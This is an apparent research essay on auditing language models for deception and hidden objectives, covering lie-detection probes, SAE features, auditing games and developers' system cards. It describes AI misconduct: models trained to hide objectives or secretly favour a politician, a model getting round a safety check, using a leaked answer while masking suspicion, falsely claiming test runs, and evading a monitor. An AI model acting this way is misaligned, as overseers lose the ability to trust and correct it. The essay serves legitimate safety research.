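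The researchers' strongest probe is a small transformer that reads many tokens in six of the model's layers. They tested it on two model organisms that both denied having the same hidden goal, though only one was lying. They removed the written reasoning so that the two sets of transcripts had the same structure. The probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With a threshold set on the original training data, the probe detected 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

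This is the best evidence so far that a probe can detect a model's own lie rather than a discussion of lying. The two models gave effectively the same denial, so the text did not help the probe tell them apart. The probe may have responded to some unrelated difference between the models, but a second test makes this less likely. In that test, the probe had to separate a model's real hidden goal from goals it didn't have, and the AUROC was as high as 0.997. Because the second test varied the goal rather than the model, differences between models alone don't explain both results.

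The way Hollinsworth and colleagues often score a transcript may also help. They run the model with the reply "Yes", run it again with the reply "No", and subtract one score from the other. If talk of dishonest lenders adds the same amount c to both scores, it cancels out:

(s_yes + c) − (s_no + c) = s_yes − s_no

This wouldn't work if the topic affected the two replies differently. An auditor could check by adding a news story about fraud to honest conversations and seeing whether the difference changes.

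### Reading another model's lies

In some tests, researchers read one model's activity while it processes another model's lies. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes probes on GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model, as it processed records of tasks that Google's Gemini had carried out. The probe for falsified statements reached an AUROC of 0.979. GLM had no plan to deceive anyone and couldn't contain Gemini's private beliefs, so the probe must have detected something that GLM represents when it reads another model's falsification.

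The probe can help an auditor find suspicious transcripts, but it doesn't provide evidence about the liar's own internal state. Even a high AUROC may not be enough in practice. When the researchers set the threshold so that 2% of neutral turns raised an alarm, the probe caught 56.8% of the falsified records. At 1%, it caught only 18.9%. False alarms also accumulate in long tasks. If they were independent, a 2% rate would give an honest record with 50 neutral turns a 64% chance of at least one (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). Because the threshold was set on neutral turns, the false-alarm rate for honest warnings about somebody else's lie could be quite different.

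Hollinsworth and colleagues similarly trained their probes on assistant turns, almost none of which the probed models had written. Only two of the models had written any of the transcripts, and their shares were 3% and 0.7%. Yet the probes also worked when the model organisms were themselves lying, which suggests that the signal depends on what the assistant in the transcript is doing, whether or not the model wrote the words.

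Perhaps lies work like emotions, and the signal tracks whoever is speaking. A probe trained on the assistant's turns might then also respond when the user lies. This is a guess, but an auditor could easily test it by moving a statement the model can identify as false from the assistant's turn to the user's and comparing the probe's scores. If the scores stay the same, the probe detects lies by either speaker, and the auditor has to check whose turn the signal appears in to tell who is lying.

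Detectors that question a model also don't need to rely on self-knowledge, because a model can judge a transcript as an outsider would. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, asked models "Did you lie?" and, separately, whether the AI in a transcript had lied. The third-person question worked better for models of every size, possibly because a model playing a role avoids breaking character. The comparison isn't clean, because the simplest third-person version let the model explain itself before giving a score, while the "Did you lie?" version allowed only a single letter.

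Hopkins and colleagues also trained detectors by fine-tuning Gemma models to answer such questions. The detectors' AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in their training data but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds. Training on one kind of claimed inability helped with another, but training on factual lies didn't help with roleplay. The detectors seem to have learned to recognize particular kinds of lie. The labels were also uncertain, since about a quarter changed when GPT-5 reviewed them.

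After a lie-detection contest in July 2026, EleutherAI found that linear probes can reverse, giving lies lower scores than honest answers. It tested five probes on a wide range of datasets, and each was significantly reversed on at least one. Flipping a probe's sign doesn't fix this, because the same probe works in the usual direction on other datasets. EleutherAI's final entry used only one such probe, and only when the transcript involved tools and a separate judge found no claims it could check.

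The results of Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that larger and more varied training sets may solve part of this problem, but their training data is still mostly artificial, and only 5.5% of it includes written reasoning. Before using such a probe on loan conversations, an auditor should test it separately on honest assistants that read about lies, hear them from users and warn people about them, because an overall score can't show how the probe handles each case.

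### Who is the target?

Researchers have shown that internal signals can separate the current speaker's emotions from the other speaker's, and that a probe can separate a model's false denial from another model's true one. These results distinguish self from other, but they don't show that a signal identifies which named party a lie is aimed at.

The detectors in these tests produce a single score for whether a statement is a lie. Their training also does little to teach them to distinguish between audiences. Hollinsworth and colleagues label the assistant's final response to the user, so all their examples have the same audience, and a probe can't learn from them to tell two audiences apart.

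In an ordinary chat, the auditor can assume that the user is the target of any lie. This assumption fails when an assistant deals with several people. Suppose the assistant knows that a loan offer expires on Friday. In one conversation, it tells the user that the offer expires on Monday but gives the user's accountant the correct date. In another, it does the reverse. Each conversation contains one true statement and one false one, so a lie score pooled over each conversation could easily be the same for both.

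Scoring each message separately with the probe would show which one contains the lie, and the address on that message would show who received it. As with Kyle's desperation, the person would be identified from the context, not the probe. But the person who receives a lie isn't always the one it harms. If the assistant falsely tells the lender that the user has agreed to a fee, the lender receives the lie but the user pays the fee. If the assistant just leaves the fee out of its comparison, there may be no false statement to score.

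Emotions have targets too. When Sofroniew and colleagues strongly increased the "angry" vector in the blackmail scenario, Alex revealed Kyle's affair to the whole company. The vector came from stories that had nothing to do with Kyle, so the information that made him the target must have come from the emails.

Researchers could test for a target signal directly by using conversations like the two about the Friday deadline, keeping the wording the same and swapping only the recipients. They would train a probe to identify who was deceived and test it on people who weren't in the training data. The probe should also work at a token after both messages, where it can't simply read the recipient from the current message. Even a probe that passes these tests might have learned only who received a false statement. The lie about the user agreeing to a fee would help check for this, because its recipient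 and its victim are different people.

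## Could a feature-based audit miss whom a hidden objective serves or harms?

The party that a hidden objective serves may never appear in the conversation. In an experiment from March 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to avoid telling users to see a doctor. This could harm users, but the model did it to get high scores from a computer program used in its training. An auditor who saw features for "doctor" and "omission" might reasonably have suspected that the model was serving an insurer.

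Marks, Treutlein and colleagues describe the experiment in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. After they trained the model, four teams who knew nothing about its objective tried to discover what it was.

### A model that tries to please its grader

Developers often train chat models with a reward model, a second network trained to predict how highly people would rate an answer. The chat model learns to write answers that score well, so it can also learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Marks and colleagues wanted a model that did this as a general policy. They call the objective reward-model sycophancy, which means doing whatever the model believes reward models rate highly, even if it knows users wouldn't want it.

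The researchers started with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, and trained it on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study. The documents describe 52 biases in reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of them. Under one bias, reward models supposedly penalize answers that admit such flaws, which gave the model a reason to keep quiet about them. They also trained the model to resist questioning about its objective.

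The finished model exploited the other five biases too, although nobody had rewarded it for doing so. It also adopted new ones. If a news article in the prompt reported that reward models favor code blocks, the model tended to put a needless code block in its answer to an unrelated question. It did this less often when the article attributed the preference to another group, such as mathematicians.

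That comparison of the model's behaviour is the best evidence of whom its objective served. The researchers kept the preference the same and changed only who held it. A model that had only learned 47 habits would also put chocolate in recipes, but there would be no reason for its response to depend on whose preference it read about.

### How three teams found the objective

| Team | Access | What led to the discovery | Hours of work |
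|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model weights, training data, SAEs | A feature for reward-model bias | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model weights, training data, SAEs | Odd behaviours, then a feature for reward-model bias | 31 |
| 3 | Model weights, training data, no SAEs | The model's own hints, then a keyword search | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Did not find it | More than 70 |

The hours each team took are a poor measure of what SAEs contribute. One researcher on Team 2 solved the puzzle in 90 minutes, and the organisers then counted that researcher separately as Team 1.

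Team 2 first chatted with the model and noted its odd behaviours. They then found a feature that was active when the model suddenly changed the subject, for example to recommend a film. Features with similar directions led them to 44 training transcripts that contained tags left over from the model's private notes. They prefilled the model's replies with such a tag, meaning that they started the replies with it, and this got the model to show more odd behaviours. They listed these behaviours in a prompt, and a feature for reward-model bias was the eighth most active on that prompt.

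Team 3 also used prefilling, and noticed that the model kept mentioning reward models and an Oxford study. The team planned to search the training data for these terms, but found the documents first by searching for a fictional name from another transcript.

Team 4 came close to missing whom the hidden objective serves or harms. When it asked the model to rate its own sycophancy from 1 to 10, the average answer was 8.5, but that rating doesn't show whether the model flatters its users or its grader.

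### From an active feature to an objective

Team 1 had the shortest route from a feature to the answer:

| Step | What it established | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Write a prompt about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" | Where to look | The game's instructions |
| Inspect the active features | The concept of reward-model bias is active | The SAE |
| Read the texts that activate the feature most | Reward models favour certain answers | Training documents |
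| Ask the model about these biases and search for more | The model knows about the biases | The model's answers and training documents |
| Compare the biases with the model's odd habits | The model acts on the biases | Transcripts |

Only the second step depended on the model's internal activity. The documents showed who favours what, and the transcripts linked those preferences to the model's own behaviour. The organisers told the teams about one of the habits, a tendency to end poems with a verse about the poem itself, and asked them to explain it.

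The feature alone couldn't have shown whether the model knew about the biases, was describing them or was exploiting them. When Marks and colleagues had trained their model on the documents but had not yet begun the second stage of training, it exploited the biases about as often as ordinary Claude 3.5 Haiku. It had learned about the biases without adopting the objective. A feature for reward-model bias could well be active both before and after the second stage, though the researchers don't report that comparison.

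### What did the SAE contribute?

After the game, Marks and colleagues compared eight techniques. They already knew the hidden objective, so their results show what each technique can find rather than whether an auditor would have thought to use it.

| Technique | Result |
|---|---|
| Keyword search of the training data | Worked for some terms, such as "AI model" |
| Search for documents with a similar meaning | Often worked with descriptions of biases, usually failed with examples of biased answers |
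| Prefilling the model's reply | On one prompt, 11% of replies mentioned reward models or training with human feedback |
| Having the model write as someone other than the assistant | Revealed the biases in 1.2% of simulated chats and 11.4% of plain-text completions |
| Inspecting active SAE features | Found reward-model bias features on many prompts |
| Finding features that cause a behaviour | Found the same kind of feature, but only with well-chosen settings |
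| Inspecting features at the start of the assistant's turn | Found two such features on ordinary questions |
| Adding random noise to the model's activity | Revealed the biases in fewer than 1% of answers |

The second row weakens the case for SAEs. When the researchers used Team 1's prompt as a search query, one of the invented documents ranked 20th, even though the search used a small separate model instead of the one under audit. Team 1's feature may therefore have responded to text about AI misbehaviour in general, much as a search engine would.

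SAEs did better with examples of the behaviour. When the model wrote a recipe with chocolate in it, a reward-model bias feature could be active even though the recipe mentioned neither AI nor training. This is good evidence that the model connected the recipe with what it had learned about reward models, but it doesn't show what the connection was. For some biases, strengthening the feature made the biased answer less likely, which the researchers couldn't explain. An auditor therefore can't tell from the direction of the effect whether the model is pursuing a bias or avoiding it.

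The SAE's training data also included the invented documents, an advantage that most audits wouldn't offer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues repeated the audit with AI agents and an SAE trained only on generic text. This SAE didn't reliably help. It had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but agents found no feature for reward-model bias itself, so they could see what the model was doing but not whom the behavior was meant to please. Agents with a different tool, which describes a vector in sentences, sometimes found the hidden objective without access to any training data.

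### Reading about a bias and acting on it

In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released a public copy of the experiment, described in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They gave Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, the same objective and trained the model to hide it. The new model hid the objective better than the original had, revealing almost nothing even when it was made to write as someone other than the assistant.

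They also looked for features with a public SAE that had not been trained on the invented documents. One feature was active when the model exploited a bias, for example by quoting a country's population for no reason or urging users to vote. The same feature was active on the documents that describe the biases, which suggests that the model had linked its behavior to the documents it was trained on. An auditor who sees only this feature therefore can't tell whether the model is processing text about a bias or acting on one.

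The label would have been a problem too. In the original Llama, the feature responds mainly to scientific and technical text, including chemistry and machine learning, so an auditor would probably have labelled it something like "technical content". Sheshadri and colleagues say they are unsure whether finding the feature would have helped a team uncover the objective.

The small study of concealment and confession used this open model. The researcher took 3,573 prompts, each with one answer that hid the objective and one that admitted it, and averaged the model's activity over each answer. The study reported 43 features that were significantly stronger when the answer hid the objective. The difference disappeared when the researcher averaged over the whole conversation.

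Dilution could explain this, because the two transcripts for each prompt share the same conversation and differ only at the end. The published code also compares all the concealing answers with all the confessing ones, rather than comparing the two answers to each prompt. Ordinary variation between conversations could easily hide the remaining difference.

So the result shows that the signal is in the assistant's answer, but it shows very little about roles, because the roles never change. In every pair, the assistant either hides its own objective from the user or admits it. A feature for "the assistant is hiding something" and a feature for evasive language in general would both pass this test.

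The examples suggest that the features respond to evasive language. One responds to stock phrases such as "As an AI language model", and another to praise for the user's question. The praise feature also separated the two kinds of answer in the original Llama, about half as strongly, even though that model had no objective to hide. To test whether the features track who is hiding something, a researcher could add answers in which the assistant openly explains how another model concealed its objective, and answers to a user who is hiding something.

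### Feature tools against other tools

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test than a single model with a single objective. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each of which has one of 14 hidden behaviours and has learned not to admit it. An AI agent questions a model, with or without an extra tool, and then makes ten guesses about the behaviour. A run succeeds if any guess is right.

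| Tool | Reads the model's internals? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain-text completions, with many generated prompts | No | 58.0% |
| Simulated user messages, with many generated prompts | No | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with many generated prompts | No | 51.6% |
| Ordinary conversation only | No | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | No | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

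SAEs helped little on any type of model. Tools that read or edit a model's internals helped most with models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On these models, the five such tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for conversation alone. With the stronger training against confession, the tools made the agent slightly worse.

These figures may understate what SAEs can do, because the agent was a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and often misused good evidence. For example, when the SAE showed features for competitive programming in a model that cheats on programming tests, the agent asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating.

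The SAE clearly helped the agent audit one version of a model that argues against regulating AI when users bring up specific laws. The agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs through conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE. The features pointed to AI governance and criticism of government systems, which gave the agent a topic. It then learned the model's attitude by asking about AI policy until the model's opposition became clear.

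Another model gives Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback and treats everyone else normally. No tool that reads or edits the model's internals helped to find this behaviour, but with simulated user messages the agent found it in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. When the model wrote the user's side of a chat, it often produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then posed as people from different AI companies and compared the answers. Changing the party exposed the favouritism, as it did with the articles about reward models and mathematicians.

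*AuditBench* also includes a model that subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions. But the benchmark gives each run a single verdict, so it can't distinguish an agent that noticed a bias but named the wrong country from one that noticed nothing.

### Secret loyalty to one person

Lamerton and Roger (2026) studied a more extreme case in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They trained three models to secretly serve one politician. When a user has extreme views and acting on them would benefit this politician, the models encourage the user to do so, even violently. Otherwise they behave like normal assistants.

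Their training data included conversations in which a different politician would benefit, and the models learned to refuse in those cases. As a result, the finished models acted for the wrong politician in at most 1 of 100 test conversations. A version trained without these conversations did so in 19 of 100, mostly for politicians similar to the intended one. That model seems to have learned loyalty to a type of person, which an auditor could easily mistake for loyalty to an individual.

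Auditors who didn't know the politician's name had no success with five standard ways of questioning the models, even if they knew what kind of user would trigger the behaviour. When they knew the name, each method worked in 0 to 17% of attempts on models with the full training. Auditors who knew both the name and the trigger could test the loyalty by swapping in other politicians. In this test, one model showed the behaviour in 18% of attempts with the right name and 4 to 8% with the others.

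Such a search quickly becomes large. With 20 possible beneficiaries, 20 possible triggers and 20 conversations for each combination, an auditor would need 8,000 conversations. A feature list could shorten the list of possible beneficiaries. If one politician's feature were unexpectedly active in unrelated conversations, it would make sense to test that politician first. But the model might be serving, opposing or just discussing the person, so the auditor would still have to run the swaps. Lamerton and Roger didn't examine the models' internals, but they suggest that others should.

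The task is easier when a model doesn't hide its hostility. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic openly. They report that a person working with an automated auditor caught all three and flagged neither of two harmless models.

### Is the assistant loyal to the lender or the user?

Suppose an auditor suspects that the assistant in the loan example has a secret loyalty, and its features include "loyalty", "concealment", "lender" and "user". These would fit an assistant that serves the lender at the user's expense and one that serves the user at the lender's expense. The auditor can separate them by creating situations in which the two parties' interests conflict:

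| Situation | Assistant loyal to the lender | Assistant loyal to the user |
|---|---|---|
| The lender's offer is the cheapest | Recommends it | Recommends it |
| A rival's offer is cheaper | Still recommends the lender's offer | Recommends the rival's offer |
| The lender's brochure hides a fee | Leaves the fee out | Points the fee out |
| The user hides some income from the lender | Alerts the lender | Keeps quiet |

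An auditor can't learn whom an assistant serves from the first situation, because both parties want the same outcome. Across the last two situations, each assistant conceals something once, so a "concealment" feature could be active equally often in both assistants. To tell them apart, the auditor has to look at whose secrets each one keeps.

Harm to the user doesn't prove loyalty to the lender either. An assistant that prefers short answers might leave out the fee and benefit the lender by accident. The auditor could check whether it also leaves out the lender's discounts. If it leaves out fees and discounts equally often, brevity is the better explanation.

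"The lender" is also ambiguous, because the assistant might favour this company, any lender, or whichever company has deployed it. To tell these apart, the auditor could change the lender's name, then let a rival deploy the assistant and see whose offers it favours. Similar companies make the best comparisons, since the politician experiment shows that a loyalty can extend to parties who resemble the intended one.

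A feature could be useful evidence if it followed these changes. Suppose a feature is active whenever the assistant gives up the user's interests for this lender, and inactive when the assistant favours a rival or protects the user. That pattern would point to loyalty to the lender, whatever the feature's label. The evidence for that loyalty would be much stronger if removing the feature also made the assistant mention the fee. A deception probe like the one Hollinsworth and colleagues trained could add evidence that the assistant lies about having a loyalty, but the auditor would still need the comparisons to learn whom it serves.

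### Objectives that leave no active features

All of this assumes that the objective is active during the audit. But whether it is active depends on the text the model is processing, so an objective stored in the weights may play no part in the audited conversations.

A single neuron shows how this works. Let c be 1 if the model is comparing loans and 0 otherwise, and let a be 1 if lender A is among them and 0 otherwise. Suppose the neuron's activation is

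max(0, c + a − 1.5)

If the model is comparing loans and one is from lender A, the neuron's activation is 0.5 and it pushes the answer towards lender A. If the user wants a recipe, or compares loans only from other lenders, the activation is 0. The rule is still in the weights in those cases, but an SAE can't detect it because the neuron adds nothing to the vector.

How serious this is depends on how often the objective applies. Reward-model sycophancy affects almost every answer. When Marks and colleagues examined the token that opens the assistant's turn in 100 ordinary chats, they found one reward-model bias feature active in 96% of the chats and another in 91%. The models that secretly support the politician are closer to the opposite case. On ordinary chats, the main ones gave words nearly the same probabilities as the original models did. This doesn't rule out internal traces, but it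 gives an auditor little reason to expect them.

Inactivity may also explain why SAEs didn't help with the model that flatters Anthropic's researchers. The SAE tool in *AuditBench* reads activity on 50 fixed, generic questions about matters such as the model's hidden goals. If the favouritism becomes active only when a user claims to work at Anthropic, the tool would miss it however good its features were.

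Fixing this weakness wouldn't fix the problem of missing roles, or vice versa. Even a tool that read every role perfectly would find nothing in the recipe conversation. And a prompt that triggers the loyalty might activate a "lender" feature without showing whether the assistant is serving the lender or exposing it.

Training data can help with both problems, because a training example often contains the trigger, the parties and the action together. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 random training conversations for how concerning they were. In a mix where one conversation in eight taught the loyalty, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating taught it. When the share was one in 32, only one of the top three did, but a single example may be enough to start an investigation. This works only if the auditor has the data and the objective is visible in it. Attackers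 may be able to use harmless-looking examples that pass on a trait without mentioning it.

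## What do developers' safety claims gain from reports of active features?

Some incidents that developers report in system cards are hard to judge from the model's behavior alone. A model that hides a mistake may have misunderstood its instructions, or it may have known that it was misleading someone. Anthropic now uses evidence from inside the model to choose between such explanations, so the omission of roles and attitudes from feature lists also affects published safety claims.

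### From a caution to a system card

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues found features for lying, power-seeking and sycophancy in Claude 3 Sonnet, but they warned against reading too much into the existence of such features. Knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things, and any model needs some way to represent a lie just to follow a detective story.

Sixteen months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the company's first to include methods from mechanistic interpretability. Later cards used internal evidence for more ambitious claims:

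| Model | Internal evidence | What Anthropic used it for |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | Changes in the model's internals during training; suppression of its awareness of being tested | Checking whether good behaviour depends on suspecting a test |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Similar suppression, and a decoder that describes activity in sentences | The same check, among others |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | SAE features, steering and a sentence decoder | Explaining misconduct, including whether the model knew it was being deceptive |
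| Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Interpretability analyses | Concluding that the model knows when its reckless actions are transgressive |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | A sentence decoder, used by a Claude model that investigates transcripts | Finding thoughts that the model did not put into words |

Features seem to have had little influence on the release decisions. Anthropic's account of its decision to release Sonnet 4.5 covers the model's capabilities and the safeguards they call for, not its internals. According to *Overview*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview card, the company restricted access to that model because of its cybersecurity skills. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to disclosed incidents involving the models'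 behaviour in cybersecurity tests.

Internal evidence contributes to that estimate indirectly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives four arguments that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Two draw on experience with earlier models and with training processes designed to be adversarial, and a third concerns how Anthropic trained the current models. The fourth relies on the alignment assessment, where the system cards report work on internals. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 cites the risk report for its own rating of "low".

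It's unclear what evidence from features would change this rating. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the card for Anthropic's November models, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the company's judgements about risk thresholds are based on "vibes". He objects that Anthropic gathers data, sees the numbers go up, and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold without saying what number would count as crossing it. He asks for such a number for biological risk. The complaint applies at least as well to features, because there is no agreed scale on which a "concealment" feature of strength 8 is twice as worrying as one of strength 4.

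All of these cards come from one developer, so they can't show how other laboratories would weigh the same evidence.

### Does the model behave well only because it suspects a test?

Some claims about a model's internals hardly depend on who does what to whom. A model might behave well in an audit because it has recognised the audit, and then the results are weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Anthropic looked for this awareness in Mythos Preview by using the sentence decoder to read the model's activity at the start of each assistant turn, after removing scenarios that openly mentioned testing. About 7.6% of turns showed awareness of being tested, mostly without any mention of it in the text, and another 9.4% were ambiguous.

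Anthropic then measured whether this awareness affected behaviour. It built three directions from pairs of similar prompts, such as a pair in which an agent realises it is being tested in one prompt but not in the other. Suppressing these directions in an earlier version of the model made that version modestly more willing to follow harmful system prompts and help with misuse. Deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little.

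A safety claim benefits when the developer suppresses the directions that represent awareness of being tested. The developer can then measure the change in the model's conduct directly and report roughly how much of the good behaviour depends on suspecting a test, without having to establish whose test the directions represent. The main doubt is whether the suppression removed all of the awareness.

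### "The model knew it was deceiving the user"

Claims about deception need more support. In a few incidents during testing, features for concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active while early versions of Mythos Preview broke rules. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* concludes that these versions "were aware their actions were deceptive", even where the model's text left this unclear.

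Anthropic's sentence doesn't identify a victim. But a reader could easily turn it into a stronger claim: a concealment feature was active, so the model knew it was deceiving the user. That inference has five premises:

- The feature's label is right.
- The model is the one concealing something.
- The user is the one it deceives.
- The model regards its own act as deceptive.
- The state that the feature represents helps to produce the act.

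Two of the incidents differ in how well these premises hold. In one, an automatic safety check stopped the model from writing a forbidden setting into a script. The model agreed that the block was appropriate, but then left the setting out and planned a comment telling the user to add it when starting the program. The check caught this too, and the model wrote a clean script.

In the other, the model accidentally saw the answer to its task among records it was not supposed to read. It submitted the answer without disclosing this, and it widened the stated margin of error so the result wouldn't look suspicious.

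| Premise | Blocked setting | Leaked answer |
|---|---|---|
| The label is right | Several related features agree | Several related features and the decoder agree |
| The model conceals | Yes, it devised the workaround | Yes, it wrote the answer |
| The user is deceived | No, the workaround was aimed at the safety check | Probably, if the user received the answer |
| The model regards the act as deceptive | Doubtful, since the decoder described it as legitimate | Well supported by the model's written reasoning |
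| The state guides the act | Anthropic gives no steering result | Anthropic gives no steering result, but the reasoning explains the act |

The feature labels are fairly reliable. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations were active while the model wrote its comment about the blocked setting. The comment mentioned none of these things, so the features were not just responding to particular words. Agreement between the features and the decoder is also reassuring, but they are not independent evidence, because both are based on the same model's activity. Anthropic also warns that the decoder can invent details, and treats a concept as solidly supported only when the decoder mentions it consistently, preferably at several tokens.

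The blocked setting shows why the target needs separate evidence. The secrecy features may have had accurate labels, and the model was certainly trying to get round the safety check. But the user would have learned about the setting from the comment. An auditor who reported that the model was deceiving the user would have been right about the kind of act but wrong about its target.

The leaked answer is less clear on this point because the decoder's output refers to avoiding suspicion but doesn't specify whose. The model may have been thinking of the user or of an imagined grader. The second is plausible because Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 sometimes acts as if a hidden grader is checking its work. Either way, the recipient would have been misled about where the answer came from. Whose suspicion the model was trying to avoid matters more for predicting what it will do when it believes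 nobody is grading it.

The evidence that the model was aware of what it was doing is also much stronger for the leaked answer. It wrote that its margin of error should look "tight but not implausibly tight", which makes sense only if it was managing someone's impression. In the case of the blocked setting, the decoder described the workaround as a legitimate requirement of the task. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the model's circumvention of a check, but not a belief that this was wrong. The blocked-setting incident appears to be one of those behind the card's general statement that the model knew its actions were deceptive. If so, that statement goes further than the detailed analysis of this case supports.

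### Does the state guide the act?

Steering can test the last premise, but the results can be hard to interpret. Strengthening the "unsafe and risky code" feature made Mythos Preview more likely to refuse to search for credentials. In some other settings, moderately strengthening a similar feature made the misconduct more common, and refusals replaced it only at higher strengths.

According to Anthropic, such a feature represents the forbidden act, which makes the idea more available to the model, but also carries disapproval of the act, which can trigger a refusal if it is strong enough. The ten emotion vectors most similar to the unsafe-code feature were all for unpleasant, intense emotions, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged".

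That similarity is slight, though. The top three each had a cosine similarity of 0.13 with the feature, so only about 1.7% (0.13²) of the feature's squared length lies along any one of them. Two random directions in a space of 4,000 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.016, so 0.13 is probably not due to chance. The steering results are stronger evidence for the dual role.

A "transgression" feature could be strongly active when a model is breaking a rule or when it is about to stop. The same level of activation might come before different actions in different contexts. To assess a safety claim, an auditor therefore has to look at what the model did next.

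The features that most reliably changed destructive behaviour had less worrying labels. Anthropic took transcripts in which the model had done something hard to undo without permission, cut them off just before the act and had the model continue many times. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made destructive actions more common and reduced the model's deliberation. Steering towards frustration, paranoia, perfectionism or caution had the opposite effect. In unmodified transcripts, positive emotions were also stronger before destructive actions than before harmless pauses to think. Too little hesitation seems to be a more important cause than malice, and an auditor searching only for malice would have missed it.

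These results came from early versions of Mythos Preview. Anthropic also found that the effects of individual features often changed during post-training. A steering result from an early version is therefore weak evidence about the released model, even if the feature is still active in similar situations.

### What the transcript can settle

The main counterargument is that auditors interpret features alongside other evidence. They can read the transcript, see which token activated the feature, and check what happens when they steer the model with it. These checks often show who is doing what to whom when the feature alone doesn't.

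A small calculation shows how the two kinds of evidence fit together. In the loan example, suppose a "concealment" feature is active in 90% of conversations where the assistant hides a fee from the user, 90% where it exposes a fee the lender has hidden, and 1% of ordinary conversations. By Bayes' rule, an active feature multiplies the odds of one explanation against another by the ratio of these rates:

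- Assistant hides a fee, against an ordinary conversation: 90% ÷ 1% = 90
- Assistant hides a fee, against assistant exposes one: 90% ÷ 90% = 1

The feature is excellent evidence that concealment is involved, but it doesn't show who is concealing something. The transcript can help show that. For example, if the assistant names the hidden fee in its reply, it isn't concealing the fee.

Internal evidence is most useful when the text already shows the act, because only one question is left to settle. In one session, an early version of Mythos 5.1 rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and told the user that one strategy had won decisively "in my runs". It had no tools for running code in that session, so the transcript alone shows that the statement was false, who made it and who received it. The only open question was whether the model knew it was false. The decoder's output at the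 tokens of that statement described a model that had never run the test and was inventing an account of having done so.

Timing can also support a safety claim. No concerning features were active when Mythos Preview wrote the search that exposed the leaked answer. Features for cheating and for having privileged information became active once the answer appeared. This order is the main evidence that the model came across the answer by accident and then decided to use it.

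### Where context runs out

Context helps less when the model's plan doesn't appear in the text. In one pattern Anthropic found, Mythos 5.1 judged that a caveat was important but left it out of its answer. The missing caveat has no token of its own, though an auditor may find a sign of it somewhere in the model's activity. Even then, the text doesn't show whether the model omitted the caveat to mislead the user, to please a grader or to keep the answer short.

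Models can also act covertly with very little written reasoning, which leaves an auditor little text to interpret. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 had to complete a harmful side task on a computer while another model read everything it wrote. It succeeded without detection in about 13% of attempts with extended reasoning and about 22% without it. Anthropic had optimised the prompts for stealth, so these rates don't show how often the model would try such a thing unprompted.

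A second difficulty is that an AI agent may deal with many parties, such as a user, a safety check, other developers, copies of itself and a grader that may not exist. During internal use, Mythos 5.1 occasionally got round safety checks by overstating to them what the user had authorised. A list with "user", "authorisation" and "deception" would fit that act, but it would also fit a user lying to the model about what they are authorised to do.

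Feature lists also miss attitudes, such as whether a model believes what it represents. In other cases, Mythos 5.1 took a consequential step that nobody had requested while internally representing the user as having approved it. If the model believed this, it was mistaken about permission and may not have intended to go behind the user's back. The case is more serious if the representation was more like an excuse. A feature list would show "user" and "approval" either way.

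The remaining problem is that people can read two transcripts closely, but not everything a model produces in training. In the Mythos Preview pipeline, a Claude model filtered out the groups of transcripts that looked innocent, so the result depends on how well that filter identifies who does what. Suppose most conversations in a group are about fraud in the news, but in one of them the assistant also helps commit fraud. If the filter judges the group by its typical conversation, it will discard that one before a person sees it.

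The filter could also be slightly too lenient toward related models. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 graded bad behaviour more leniently when told that the transcript came from Claude. The difference was only 0.1 points on a ten-point scale, so it probably matters much less than ordinary misreadings. A developer can easily check for it by hiding the transcript's origin.

### False alarms

A feature can be active and correctly labeled even when the accusation it seems to support is false. The usual tests of a feature won't reveal this. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations for each of several features to test specificity, meaning whether the concept is present when the feature is active. Strong activations fitted the labels very well and weak ones less so. But a "concealment" feature could get a perfect score on such a test even if every text involved concealment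 by somebody other than the assistant.

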